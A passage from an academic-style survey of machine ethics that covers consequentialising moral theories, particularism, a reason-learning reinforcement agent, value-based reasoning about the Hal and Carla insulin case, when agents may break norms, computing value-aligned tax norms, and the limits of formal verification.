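If the robot chooses B and the customer takes the first option, the result is three jobs worse than with A. B never beats A by more than two jobs, so the robot has no strong excuse and should have preferred A to B. By the same reasoning, it should prefer B to C and C to A, so its preferences would form a circle.

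They therefore keep weak excuses, and prove that an agent minimises its inexcusable responsibility exactly when no other strategy dominates the one it chooses. This is essentially the standard that Bench-Capon borrowed from Horty for his consequentialist agent. Without excuses, minimising passive responsibility is the same as minimising regret, meaning the largest gap between what the agent achieves and what it could have achieved given what the others did. An agent can use both results to guide its choice before acting. Neither distinguishes between ways of bringing about the same outcome, because the values are formulas about states over time and the formulas in this version cannot mention actions.

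### Any theory as a ranking of outcomes

The designer who adds "the doctor has injected him" to the state is using a general strategy that philosophers call consequentialising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as combining act-consequentialism with a ranking of outcomes so that the result gives the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as some non-consequentialist theory. Applied to transition systems, the argument runs as follows:

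1. A moral theory's verdicts depend on certain features of actions, such as whether an action breaks a promise.
2. A description of the outcome can include all these features. If someone breaks a promise, the outcome is a world in which she has broken it.
3. For any theory, some ranking of these outcomes puts exactly the permitted options at the top in every choice.
4. An agent that always chooses a top-ranked outcome therefore matches the theory's verdicts.
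5. A transition system can contain such outcomes and a ranking of them, so it can match any theory.

Part of the appeal is simplicity. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* finds something compelling in the idea of telling agents how to rank the worlds they could bring about and then directing them to bring about the highest-ranked one.

The second premise requires very detailed outcomes. If each lethal injection lowers a world's rank, the doctor should inject one patient to stop a colleague from injecting two. The model can forbid this only if the outcome records that she gave the injection herself. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. The ranking may also have to depend on the time, since otherwise it could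 require her to lie today to keep herself from lying twice tomorrow.

Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) argues against the third premise. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that an option is right if and only if no available option ranks higher. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

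| Condition | What it requires | A theory that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | the same options are right whoever is choosing | nobody may violate a right, even to prevent others from violating more |
| No moral dilemmas | at least one option is always right | absolute bans that can conflict |
| Dominance | if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x | any option is right if it produces at least 80% of the best available well-being |

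For the last row, suppose the options produce well-being of 100, 80 and 120. The minimum is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the minimum falls to 80, and 80 becomes right even though 100 is still available. No fixed ranking allows this, because 80 would have to rank below 100 in the first choice and equal to it in the second.

Another of Brown's examples, Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism, can be applied to the insulin case. The theory permits an option if it is best for everyone in total or best for everyone except the agent, so it can permit self-sacrifice. Suppose only survival counts. When Hal has money, he can take the insulin and pay, leave it and die, or take it without paying and let Carla die. The theory permits the first two and forbids the third. When neither has money, Hal cannot pay, and the theory permits both remaining options. It therefore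 forbids letting Carla die only when Hal has money, although he could leave the insulin in either case.

A consequentialiser can reply by making the ranking relative to the agent, or to the options available. Brown answers that such a ranking is no longer unique. How a world centred on Hal compares with one centred on Carla never affects anyone's choice, so one can reorder such pairs without changing any verdict. On his definition, there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise.

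This matters less to a designer than to a defender of consequentialism, because the designer wants an agent that chooses correctly and doesn't mind if several rankings would achieve that. The Liverpool models already let each agent have its own value order. Dilemmas are a more serious limit, because a ranking of finitely many options always leaves at least one that no other option beats, so it cannot represent a case in which every option is wrong. The fix for dominance, which is to include in each outcome what else the agent could have done, also requires the designer to know the right answer for each set of options before she can write the ranking.

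Even if a consequentialist version of a theory gave the same verdicts, it would leave out the theory's reasons. Brown deliberately sets those reasons aside by treating consequentialism as a claim about which acts are right, not why they are right. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics resist being consequentialised. Schroeder thinks the failure of the consequentialisers' arguments has implications for logic, economics and decision theory, which sometimes represent non-consequentialist theories in consequentialist form. A transition system with ranked outcomes also represents them in this form.

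An agent needs the reasons when it meets a new case. Suppose two agents both refuse to give lethal injections and have agreed on every case so far. The first ranks any outcome that involves a lethal injection last. The second avoids using a death as a means. A patient then needs a dose of morphine large enough that it will probably shorten his life. The first agent can't tell from its ranking whether this counts as a lethal injection. The second can check whether the morphine would relieve the pain even if it did not kill him. It would, so his death is a side effect, and the agent can go on to the other conditions.

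### Features that change sign

The argument scheme turns every plus into an argument for an action. But the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who defends moral particularism, holds that a feature that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Someone who borrows a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender. If she learns that he stole it from a library, having borrowed it from him is no longer a reason to give it back to him. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an event, but if a crowd enjoys watching someone's humiliation, their pleasure seems to make the event worse.

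Labels can handle the case of the borrowed book, since returning it can have a plus in one state and a minus in another. The designer can use conditional clauses to specify that returning a book promotes honesty if the lender owns it and demotes honesty if he stole it.

The crowd's pleasure is more difficult because it seems to count against the humiliation instead of for it. If the humiliation promotes pleasure, the scheme produces an argument for the humiliation. Ranking dignity above pleasure defeats this argument but still treats the crowd's enjoyment as a reason in favour, though an outweighed one. To remove that reason, the designer has to redefine the value, for example as pleasure that does not depend on another person's suffering.

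Dancy's challenge, like McDowell's, matters most where new kinds of situation keep arising, because a clause must then assign the right sign in cases its author did not consider. A critic can reply that people learn from examples and predict each other's moral judgements, which would be hard if reasons changed sign without a pattern. Neither side has shown how many exceptions a clause would need in practice.

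Clauses also blur a distinction that Dancy considers important, between a reason and a condition that lets a fact count as a reason. The borrower's reason for returning the book is that she borrowed it. The fact that nobody stole it is a condition for that reason to count, not a further reason. A clause joins the two facts with "and", so an agent that cites the clause will give both as its reason.

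Badea suggests using weights in MARS to model Dancy's idea that a feature's importance changes with the situation. A weight of zero would make the feature irrelevant, and a negative weight would reverse whether it counts for or against an action. But somebody has to recognise that the situation requires a different weight, and particularists think moral judgement consists in recognising this.

### An agent that learns reasons from cases

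*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, describes an agent that learns its reasons from feedback on particular cases. The agent uses Horty's logic of reasons, in which default rules lead from morally relevant facts to obligations. The rules are defeasible, and a priority order determines which rule prevails when two of them produce obligations that the agent cannot both meet.

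Her example is a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and people who fall into the water will drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can learn two rules:

- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

At first, the robot may have neither rule and go past a drowning person. A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells it that it had a reason to rescue the person, and the robot adds the rule. It learns the priority between rules in the same way. The robot uses separate components to follow the rules. A filter can block moves that would push someone into the water, while a trained network carries out rescues. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the design, calls the part that restricts the agent to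 permissible actions a "deontic filter".

Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, including some with random events and one with a larger state space. A rule-based program replaced the human judge. She reports that the agent learned to reason from the feedback and behaved accordingly. She also compared it with one based on multi-objective reinforcement learning. She calls the results promising but preliminary, and says they revealed limitations in the design and implementation. The tests do not show how the agent would cope with human judges who disagree, or with a physical setting where it first has to recognise the relevant facts.

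Because the rules attach obligations to types of action, this agent can distinguish pushing someone from another action with the same result. It does not test whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Dargasz suggests that a robot which ranks rescue above not pushing could justifiably push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. If the robot considered only that someone was drowning and someone was in the way, and its priority was fixed, it would also push five people. In her thesis, Dargasz discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem, and proposes using expected outcomes to set priorities in future work.

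The agent learns from single cases, as a particularist might recommend, but it stores each lesson as a general rule. Dargasz sees it as an advantage that these rules apply in every context with the same morally relevant facts. Dancy would object that the same fact may count differently in another context. When a rule gives the wrong result, a judge can correct the agent only after it has acted. A more specific rule for the new case will help only if the agent can detect the fact that made the difference.

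## From value reasoning to norms and laws

An agent that works out every decision from its values repeats a lot of reasoning and may be hard for other agents to predict. Hare expected careful thought about a hard case to produce a reusable principle. The insulin case is a useful test of this idea because Atkinson and Bench-Capon worked out what Hal should do in each starting state before asking which law or principle would lead him to do it.

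### Four laws for the insulin case

Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that a just legislator treats citizens equally, so she must use the morally correct order, which ranks life above freedom no matter whose they are. She also wants the best outcome for everyone from each starting state. If neither Hal nor Carla has money (q0), one of them will die, and she is indifferent about which. If only one of them has money (Carla in q1, Hal in q2), she wants it spent on more insulin so that both live. If both have money (q3), both can live, and she is indifferent about who pays.

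The table shows four possible laws for anyone in Hal's position and the faults that Atkinson and Bench-Capon find in each.

| Law | Faults |
|---|---|
| 1. He must take the insulin | In q0, it favours Hal's life over Carla's. In q2, Carla dies if he does not pay |
| 2. He must not take it unless he pays | In q1, he dies although Carla could have bought more |
| 3. He may take it, but must pay if he can | In q3, it favours Carla, who always keeps her money |
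| 4. He must take it, and must pay if he can | In q0, it favours Hal's life. In q3, it favours Carla's money |

They conclude that none of the four is both even-handed and desirable in every starting state. To avoid favouring either person, the law can only permit Hal to take the insulin and permit him to pay. The outcome then depends on his character. A self-sacrificing Hal would die needlessly in q1, and a selfish Hal would let Carla die in q2.

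A legislature that worries about selfishness may therefore prefer Law 3 and accept that it favours Carla in q3. A more controlling legislature might choose Law 4, which gives good outcomes even if everyone acts only from self-interest. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider this a political decision about how far to trust people. They credit Law 3 with a desirable outcome in every state, but it permits Hal to take the insulin without requiring him to, so a self-sacrificing Hal could still die in q1.

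A slightly more detailed law, which they do not discuss, would avoid the bias in q3. It would permit Hal to take the insulin and require him to pay only if he can and Carla cannot replace it herself. He would then have to pay in q2 but could choose whether to pay in q3. But Hal does not know whether Carla has money, and she has a reason to tell him she has none. A court could check her finances afterwards, though this would make the law more expensive to apply than Law 3.

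### A principle for Hal

Hal has to decide before any court can establish the facts. A separate principle for each starting state would be too specific, because he could not tell which one applied. A single principle for all four would be too general, because it would ignore something he does know, which is whether he has money himself. The principle that Atkinson and Bench-Capon arrive at therefore has two parts:

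- If he has money, he should take the insulin and pay for it.
- If he has no money, he may either take it or leave it.

Both parts follow from the earlier verdicts on the case where Hal does not know what Carla has. He is free to adopt the first part even if the State should not impose it on him. The second part leaves the decision to him, because nobody can demand that he sacrifice himself or put himself first.

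This is close to what Hare described. The principle is short, and Hal can check its conditions. But it doesn't cover the harder case, when he has no money, so he then has to go back to his own order of values.

### When the State can intervene

A law changes what Hal may do but doesn't provide more insulin. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also report a simulation by Alison Chorley and Bench-Capon that includes the State as a third agent.

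An earlier simulation with only Hal and Carla had shown that the model needed more detail. It had to record whether the chemist was open, since otherwise Hal could simply buy insulin. It also had to distinguish good health from a critical condition, so that Carla would not die after Hal paid her but before she could buy more insulin. Money had three levels: too little to buy insulin, enough, and more than enough. When both agents had money, neither acted until Carla's health became critical, because she was waiting for Hal to pay and he was unwilling to. She then bought insulin herself, and Hal compensated her only if he was noble or sacrificial.

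In the second simulation, the State can either supply insulin to an agent that has none or fine an agent that took someone's insulin without paying, if that agent can afford the fine. Its values are its citizens' lives, its own resources and its citizens' resources. It chooses between actions using the same kind of argument as the other agents. The table shows what happens when Hal and Carla are both selfish.

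| The State's ranking | Neither has money | Only Carla has | Only Hal has | Both have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, own resources, citizens' resources | State gives insulin | State gives insulin | State fines Hal and gives insulin | State fines Hal and gives insulin |
| Lives, citizens' resources, own resources | State gives insulin | State gives insulin | State gives insulin | State gives insulin |
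| Own resources, lives, citizens' resources | nothing | Carla buys insulin | State fines Hal | State fines Hal and Carla buys insulin |

Carla buys insulin only if she expects the State to put its own resources before her life. Otherwise she saves her money and lets the State pay. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this to the British National Health Service, which at first supplied prescribed medicines free. Over time, it began to seem odd that people who could afford their medicines did not pay for them, and the government introduced charges, broadly for people in work.

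Hal stops compensating Carla when the State will supply her, unless he is noble or sacrificial. This makes the most difference to a self-interested Hal, who would otherwise pay in q2 to save her life. Once the State supplies her, her life is no longer at risk, so paying would only give her more money, and he ranks his own money above hers.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest two remedies. The State could make the fine larger than the cost of compensation, but this works only if Hal has more than enough money. Alternatively, the model could include a value for avoiding the social stigma of a fine. If Hal ranks this value highly enough, he will pay compensation even if he is selfish.

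They also suggest that a well-intentioned State works against the development of a moral sense. The simulation does not show this, because it does not model how agents acquire or lose their value orders. If the State withdrew its help, the same self-interested Hal would again have his old reason to pay. State intervention also does not always prevent deaths, although Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest it does. In the last row of the table, a State that prioritises its own resources fines Hal but leaves a penniless Carla without insulin.

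### When an agent should break a rule

Even a good law can give the wrong result in a situation its author did not foresee. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. Suppose the rule is meant to keep people in the park safe, and the council enforces it with bollards. A computer can prove from a model of the park that no vehicle will get in. But if somebody in the park has a heart attack, the bollards will also stop the ambulance and put that person in danger.

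If the council puts up a sign instead, the ambulance can enter, but its driver has two conflicting duties, to help the patient and to keep vehicles out. For such conflicts, researchers in AI and law have borrowed principles from legal practice, such as preferring the more specific rule, the more recent one or the one from the higher authority. These don't help much here, because neither duty is a special case of the other, and the patient's need for an ambulance doesn't depend on who made the rules or when. Comparing values gives a clear answer, because the ban exists to protect people in the park, and in this case breaking it protects them better.

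Punishments can make the problem worse. In their earlier paper, Bench-Capon and Modgil distinguish sanctions that act as a charge, such as a library fine, from those meant to deter. A deterrent also discourages people from breaking a rule even when they should break it. Officials can waive the punishment, but only if they agree that the person was right to break the rule.

An agent also has to decide how to break a rule. Bench-Capon and Modgil consider a driver in Britain, where people drive on the left, who finds a stationary obstacle in her lane. A car is coming the other way, and both cars can stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions.

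If she keeps to her lane, she must stop or hit the obstacle, and if she stops, she makes no progress. If she changes lane, she gets past only if the oncoming driver stops, and she risks a head-on collision if he does not. Mounting the pavement could injure pedestrians. A driver who puts safety first will therefore obey the rule and wait. If no car is coming, she can change lane safely, which is better than waiting or mounting the pavement. Her values determine both whether she should break the rule and which way of breaking it is best.

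Once an agent has broken a rule for a good reason, it can add an exception to the rule. Bench-Capon and Modgil give the example of American courts, which developed an exception for cars to the Fourth Amendment's restrictions on searches. They also quote Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person in urgent need who takes another's property is not, strictly speaking, committing theft. If Aquinas is right, Hal does not break the rule against theft, because the rule never covered his case.

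### Exceptions in the ant society

An agent can apply an exception only if its model contains the facts the exception depends on. Bench-Capon shows how this affects a society of ants and grasshoppers that starts with bans on playing in summer and on feeding anyone who played.

These norms keep everybody alive, but members of the society might reasonably complain. The displeasure of working cancels out the pleasure of feasting, nobody has any choice, and there is no time for music or science. Bench-Capon therefore considers several changes, and the 2017 paper with Modgil develops them. The table shows some of the resulting norms and what the designer has to add to the model so that agents can follow them.

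| Norm | What the model must record |
|---|---|
| Meet an agent's first request for food, but give food only once | whether the agent has already received food |
| Either work or play in an approved way, such as making music | what kind of play it is |
| Do not demand food that others need to survive | who has the power to make demands, and how much others need |
| Give to those who cannot support themselves for a good reason | why the agent has no food |
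| Honour agreements | who agreed to what |

The first of these norms splits q6 in two, as recording a promise does. The ant must feed the grasshopper if the grasshopper has not received food before, and must refuse if the grasshopper has.

This norm lets each agent play safely for one year, provided they don't both play in the same summer. If they do, neither will have any food to give, so the agents still need the ban on playing or an agreement about whose turn it is.

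The original diagram had only two values, life and pleasure. After the changes, Bench-Capon and Modgil rank eight: life, honesty, culture, generosity, deference, justice, bodily pleasure and frivolity, in that order.

Bench-Capon and Modgil's discussion of power shows that fitting norms to values does not make the norms fair. Suppose a few strong agents can force the others to hand over their surplus food. If culture ranks highly, there is a reason to favour this arrangement, because it gives the strong time to produce culture. If deference is also a value, the weak have a reason to accept their position. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare the result to feudalism. These arguments follow from the value order, but a weak agent could reasonably ask why deference should count as a value.

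### How predictable is an agent that breaks rules?

One objection to letting agents break rules is that others may no longer be able to rely on those agents. In the simulation with the State, Carla can safely save her money if the State has announced that it will supply insulin. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say she would be foolhardy not to buy her own if officials could decide each case as they liked. Similarly, the driver who changes lane can do so safely only if the oncoming driver does what she expects.

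Bench-Capon and Modgil's argument about the park suggests the reply that a proof that agents will comply with a norm, and that compliance will have good results, covers only the situations in the model. Outside the model, a rule-bound agent's actions may still be easy to predict, but their results are not. In the park example, everyone knows that the bollards will stop a vehicle, but the council did not expect them to prevent a rescue.

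People can also predict the behaviour of an agent that breaks rules if they know its values. If they know that an ambulance driver puts life first, they can expect her to enter the park in an emergency. Atkinson and Bench-Capon see a similar advantage in a common moral code, which lets people rely on strangers. But publishing an agent's value order is not enough to make it predictable, because two agents with the same order may label an action differently, as the disagreement over the ant's refusal showed.

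A designer could allow an agent to break a rule only when obeying it would harm a value the rule is meant to serve. This would let the ambulance in. But Bench-Capon and Modgil say the rule about driving on the left serves progress as well as safety, so an impatient driver could pass the same test whenever the rule held her up. The agent would still need to rank safety above progress, and other drivers would have to trust that it did.

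### Choosing norms by their results

A designer may not control the agents. The operator of an online market, for example, can set its rules but usually cannot decide how the buyers and sellers reason. Such a designer can instead start with a value and look for the norms that best promote it. Researchers often use functions that measure how far a norm promotes a value, but according to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, they typically neglect to formalise them.

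It highlights earlier work by Carles Sierra and colleagues as the exception. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines a value through an agent's preferences between states. For a given agent and value, a function assigns each pair of states a number from –1 to 1. A positive number means that the agent prefers the second state to the first, and a larger number means a stronger preference, which a plus or minus sign alone cannot show.

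A norm changes the transitions. Without taxes, for example, receiving a salary adds the whole amount to a person's money, while under a 20% tax it adds only 80%. To measure a norm's alignment with a value, Sierra and colleagues consider the possible paths through the world as the norm has changed it:

alignment = (sum of the preferences over every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

The result is the average preference per step, with every step weighted equally. If there are too many paths to check, a program can draw a random sample of paths of a fixed length. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) likewise compares two norms by the difference in how well they align with a value.

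Suppose each of two norms allows only one path, and each path has three steps.

| Norm | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | –0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first norm has the higher alignment, although it is the only one that demotes the value. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that some people may prefer a steady increase, and suggest that the variance of the preferences might also be informative. Averaging seems reasonable for income, because a good year can make up for a bad one. It is much less suitable for a value such as not harming people, since later benefits to others do not undo an injury.

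In some cases, the steps in between make no difference at all. Suppose each state has a score, and the preference for a step is the new score minus the old one. When we add up the steps, all the intermediate scores cancel out:

(f₁ – f₀) + (f₂ – f₁) + (f₃ – f₂) = f₃ – f₀

The average then depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps. One of Sierra and colleagues' own definitions of equality has this form. It measures the difference between two players' total earnings as a share of the larger total.

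They test it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. They compare three norms: no tax, a fixed tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. They simulate 20,000 games of ten rounds for each comparison, with players choosing at random from the available actions.

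Under this definition of equality, the incremental tax does best whenever one player always makes the same move and the other chooses at random. The fixed tax does no better than no tax, because it reduces both players' earnings in the same proportion. When both players choose at random, all the norms do equally well.

This definition of equality leaves something out, for example in a ten-round game where one player always cooperates and the other defects in five rounds.

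| Norm | Cooperator's total | Other player's total | Gap as a share of the larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 30 | 75 | 60% |
| Fixed tax | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Incremental tax | 15 | 35 | 57% |

The incremental tax takes half of the poorer player's earnings and more than half of the richer player's to reduce the gap by three percentage points. Nobody receives the money it collects. It also removes the benefit of cooperating, since each player gets 3 whether they both cooperate or both defect. If equality is the only value in the calculation, none of these effects counts against the tax.

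### Searching for the best taxes

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use a program to search for the norms. They score only the last state of each path, from –1 to 1, and average the scores over many simulated paths.

Their example is a society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade tax. Each agent starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the program divides the agents into five equal groups by wealth, collects a share of each agent's wealth, adds 5% to the resulting fund and pays it out again. Four norms control this process:

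- a tax rate for each wealth group;
- the share of the fund that each group receives;
- the probability of catching an evader, which cannot exceed 50%;
- the fine for an evader who gets caught.

The program has to choose twelve numbers. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the better candidates to produce new ones. It tests each candidate on 500 simulated paths of ten steps.

Montes and Sierra define equality as 1 – 2G, where G is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. They define fairness as 2E – 1, where E is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group. They also search using a combined goal, roughly the product of the two scores, and a compromise that makes the lower score as high as possible.

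| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Combined goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the starting state | 0.34 | –0.59 | –0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | –0.28 | –0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combined goal | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Best compromise | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms chosen for equality almost eliminate inequality, with a Gini index of about 0.025, but only about 36% of evaders end up in the poorest group. The norms chosen for fairness put about 96% of them there, largely through taxes and redistribution rather than by catching more evaders or fining them more heavily. Evaders who escape detection tend to become rich, so these norms tax the two richest groups at 72% and 66% and give most of the money to the middle groups. The poorest group gets only 2% of the fund, so evaders who fall into it cannot recover.

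This treatment also affects many honest people. The poorest group always has 40 members, so even if all ten evaders are in it, the other 30 paid their taxes. The fairness score does not measure what happens to them. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverish many law-abiding citizens, but the program is only applying the definition of fairness they gave it.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, shows which norms are responsible for a result. It averages the improvement each norm makes over every order in which the four norms could come into force. For equality, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement. For fairness, they contribute 0.19, while the other three norms contribute between 0.42 and 0.46 each.

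For the combined goal, the tax rates have a Shapley value of zero. They may still have an effect, because a norm's contributions can average to zero when it helps in some combinations and does harm in others.

The evaders in this model try to avoid tax at every step, however high the fine. Fines can therefore make them poorer but cannot deter them, although deterrence is a common reason for having fines. Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on the kinds of agents in the society.

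The insulin laws show why this matters. Suppose we score each law by the number of survivors, assuming that Hal is selfish but obeys the law and that Carla buys insulin if she needs it and can afford it. If the four starting states are equally likely, the results are as follows.

| Law | q0 | q1 | q2 | q3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Must take it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2. Must not take it unless he pays | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
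| 3. May take it, must pay if he can | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 4. Must take it, must pay if he can | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| May take it, may pay | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

If Hal is sacrificial, Law 4 scores better than Law 3, because under Law 3 he could leave the insulin in q1 and die. With a selfish Hal, the two laws get the same score. But in q0 Law 4 forces Hal to save himself even though Carla dies as a result, while Law 3 lets him choose. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider this difference important, and a score based only on who survives cannot include it. The designer would have to add Hal's freedom to choose as a separate value and decide how many lives, if any, it is worth.

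## Who supplies the states, the labels and the order

Each score for an insulin law depends on a diagram that two researchers drew by hand for a single dilemma between two people. To act in a new situation, an agent needs a diagram of that situation, with labels on the arrows and an order over the values. Either a person must write these, or a program must obtain them from data or from other agents.

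### How fast the diagram grows

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, each person has six possible states, so n people have 6ⁿ joint states. In the later simulation, health and money have three levels each, and the state also includes whether the chemist is open. If a dead person still cannot have insulin, each person has 15 possible states, so n people have 2 × 15ⁿ joint states, counting the chemist as open or closed.

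| People | Original model | With the simulation's extra facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 450 |
| 5 | 7,776 | about 1.5 million |
| 10 | about 60 million | about 1.15 trillion |

These totals are upper limits. Only 19 of the 36 states appear in the diagram of what can happen after Hal loses his insulin, and a program can generate states as needed from a few rules about actions. But the number of joint actions also multiplies with each added person, so ten people who can each do one of three things have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions at every step.

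Faster computers can handle a larger diagram, but the designer still has to decide which facts to include. In the first version of the insulin model, for example, compensation made no difference to Carla if she already had money, because the model recorded only whether she had any. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added this detail and the other missing facts to stop the program from generating spurious arguments, such as one for Hal to buy insulin himself. They recognised these arguments as spurious because they already knew the story. An agent in an unfamiliar situation can't check its model this way.

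### Facts that nobody put in the diagram

Bench-Capon uses the armed grasshopper as an example of a fact the designer did not foresee. The ant might judge an action by its actual results, its expected results or Horty's dominance test. Bench-Capon argues that all three have the same defect here, because each depends on the outcomes in the diagram, and the diagram does not include the ant being shot.

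van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, distinguish uncertainties, which designers can study with evidence, from unknowns. They are concerned with robots that keep learning after their release. The designers of such a robot do not know what it will learn, where people will use it or how it will change those places. One proposed solution is to give the robot human values, in the hope that these will guide it in situations nobody predicted.

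A value order can guide an agent only through consequences the agent knows about. The ant may rank his own life above everything else and still refuse the grasshopper, because no arrow in his diagram leads from refusing to his death.

Van Lier and colleagues describe four other obstacles to encoding values in a robot:

- It is unclear who has the authority to choose the values when not everyone can take part.
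- A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- Values change over time.
- It may be impossible to encode values with all their exceptions and background assumptions.

They conclude that some misaligned behaviour is inevitable and that designers should aim to keep the remaining risk limited, justified and open to reassessment. They compare this to building a playground, where children will sometimes fall but the builder can make sure they do not fall far or land on hard ground. For the ant, this might mean a general precaution such as stopping to reassess whenever another agent does something the diagram does not allow for.

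Bench-Capon proposes letting the grasshopper add her warning to the ant's argument graph. This gives the ant another argument but doesn't correct his transition diagram, so he still can't use the diagram to work out whether she will come back with the gun next winter.

Such a warning may be a lie, so the agent has to decide whether to believe it before choosing an action. Bench-Capon suggests considering how trustworthy the informant is, how likely the claim is in itself, and whether any evidence supports it.

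A strict value order makes this step especially important. Suppose a well-fed grasshopper wants the ant's surplus for a party and claims to have a gun. The ant ranks life above pleasure and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that she is telling the truth. If he counts even a small risk of death as a loss of life, he has to hand over the food to her and to anyone else who makes the same claim. He can avoid this by leaving unlikely claims out of his graph, as Bench-Capon allows when the ant disbelieves the grasshopper, but then somebody has to decide how unlikely a claim must be before the ant ignores it.

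### What formal verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a system has a stated property. In one common method, model checking, a program examines every state a model can reach. If the property fails, the program can usually show a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect model checking to help with more complicated versions of their scenarios.

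In the original insulin model, for example, suppose that Hal always takes the insulin and pays if he can, and that Carla buys a replacement if she needs one and can afford it. One might want to prove that both survive whenever at least one of them has money. There are three starting states to check:

1. If only Carla has money, she replaces the insulin herself.
2. If only Hal has money, he buys insulin and gives it to her.
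3. If both have money, Hal buys the replacement.

Both people survive in all three cases, so the property holds. But the original model does not record whether the chemist is open. If the chemist stays closed until Carla's need becomes critical, she dies however much money they have. Like the proof about vehicles in the park, this proof covers only the situations in the model.

A proof about an agent's behaviour also takes the labels and value order as given. A checker could prove that a selfish Hal always follows his value order, even when that means letting Carla die. To prove that he behaves well, someone must first define good behaviour in terms the model can express.

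### Predicting other people

Even if the diagram is complete, the agent may not know what other people will do. To predict their choices from their values, it needs to know how each person ranks those values. In the insulin case, there are six possible strict orders of the four values, even if everyone ranks each person's life above that person's freedom. If nine strangers could each hold any of these orders, there would be 6⁹, or about ten million, combinations.

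Atkinson and Bench-Capon think it is safest to assume that strangers are selfish. This still lets an agent make useful predictions. For example, the State can expect Carla to buy insulin if she can afford it and nobody else will supply it, but it should not expect Hal to pay her. The drawback is that the State will supply her with insulin even when Hal would have paid. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also point out that families, workplaces and friendships could not function if people always assumed others were selfish.

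Norms can make prediction easier, because an agent can expect others to follow them. To estimate the risk that someone will break a norm, Bench-Capon suggests considering how much they would gain and how likely they are to escape punishment. People may also have a good reason to break a norm, so a careful driver knows that an oncoming car may be on the wrong side of the road.

Bench-Capon allows an agent to take risks with its own welfare but not with other people's. Taken literally, this would rule out driving, since every journey puts others at some risk. A usable rule would have to specify how much risk to others is acceptable, and a plus or minus sign on an arrow cannot express that.

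### Looking back from each possible outcome

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, present a program that takes the probability of each outcome into account. It is based on a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The agent imagines looking back on its choice from the end of each possible course of events. It then compares that outcome with the possible outcomes of the other actions, using two questions:

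1. Did the other outcome do better by some moral principle?
2. Did the other action also have better prospects by that principle when the agent made its choice?

An outcome counts against the agent's choice only if the answer to both questions is yes. A reasonable gamble that turns out badly is therefore still acceptable. The program looks for an action that none of its possible outcomes would count against. If there is none, it adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that don't count against each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

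Their example is an automated university library. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which means using the other students' data, or it can ignore the pattern.

If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. Her chance of passing is 70% if she uses it and 30% if she does not. Recommending the book therefore raises her chance of passing from 30% to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students will find out. The table shows how the choice depends on the negative value assigned to their finding out, if passing has a value of 1.

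| Cost if the others find out | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |

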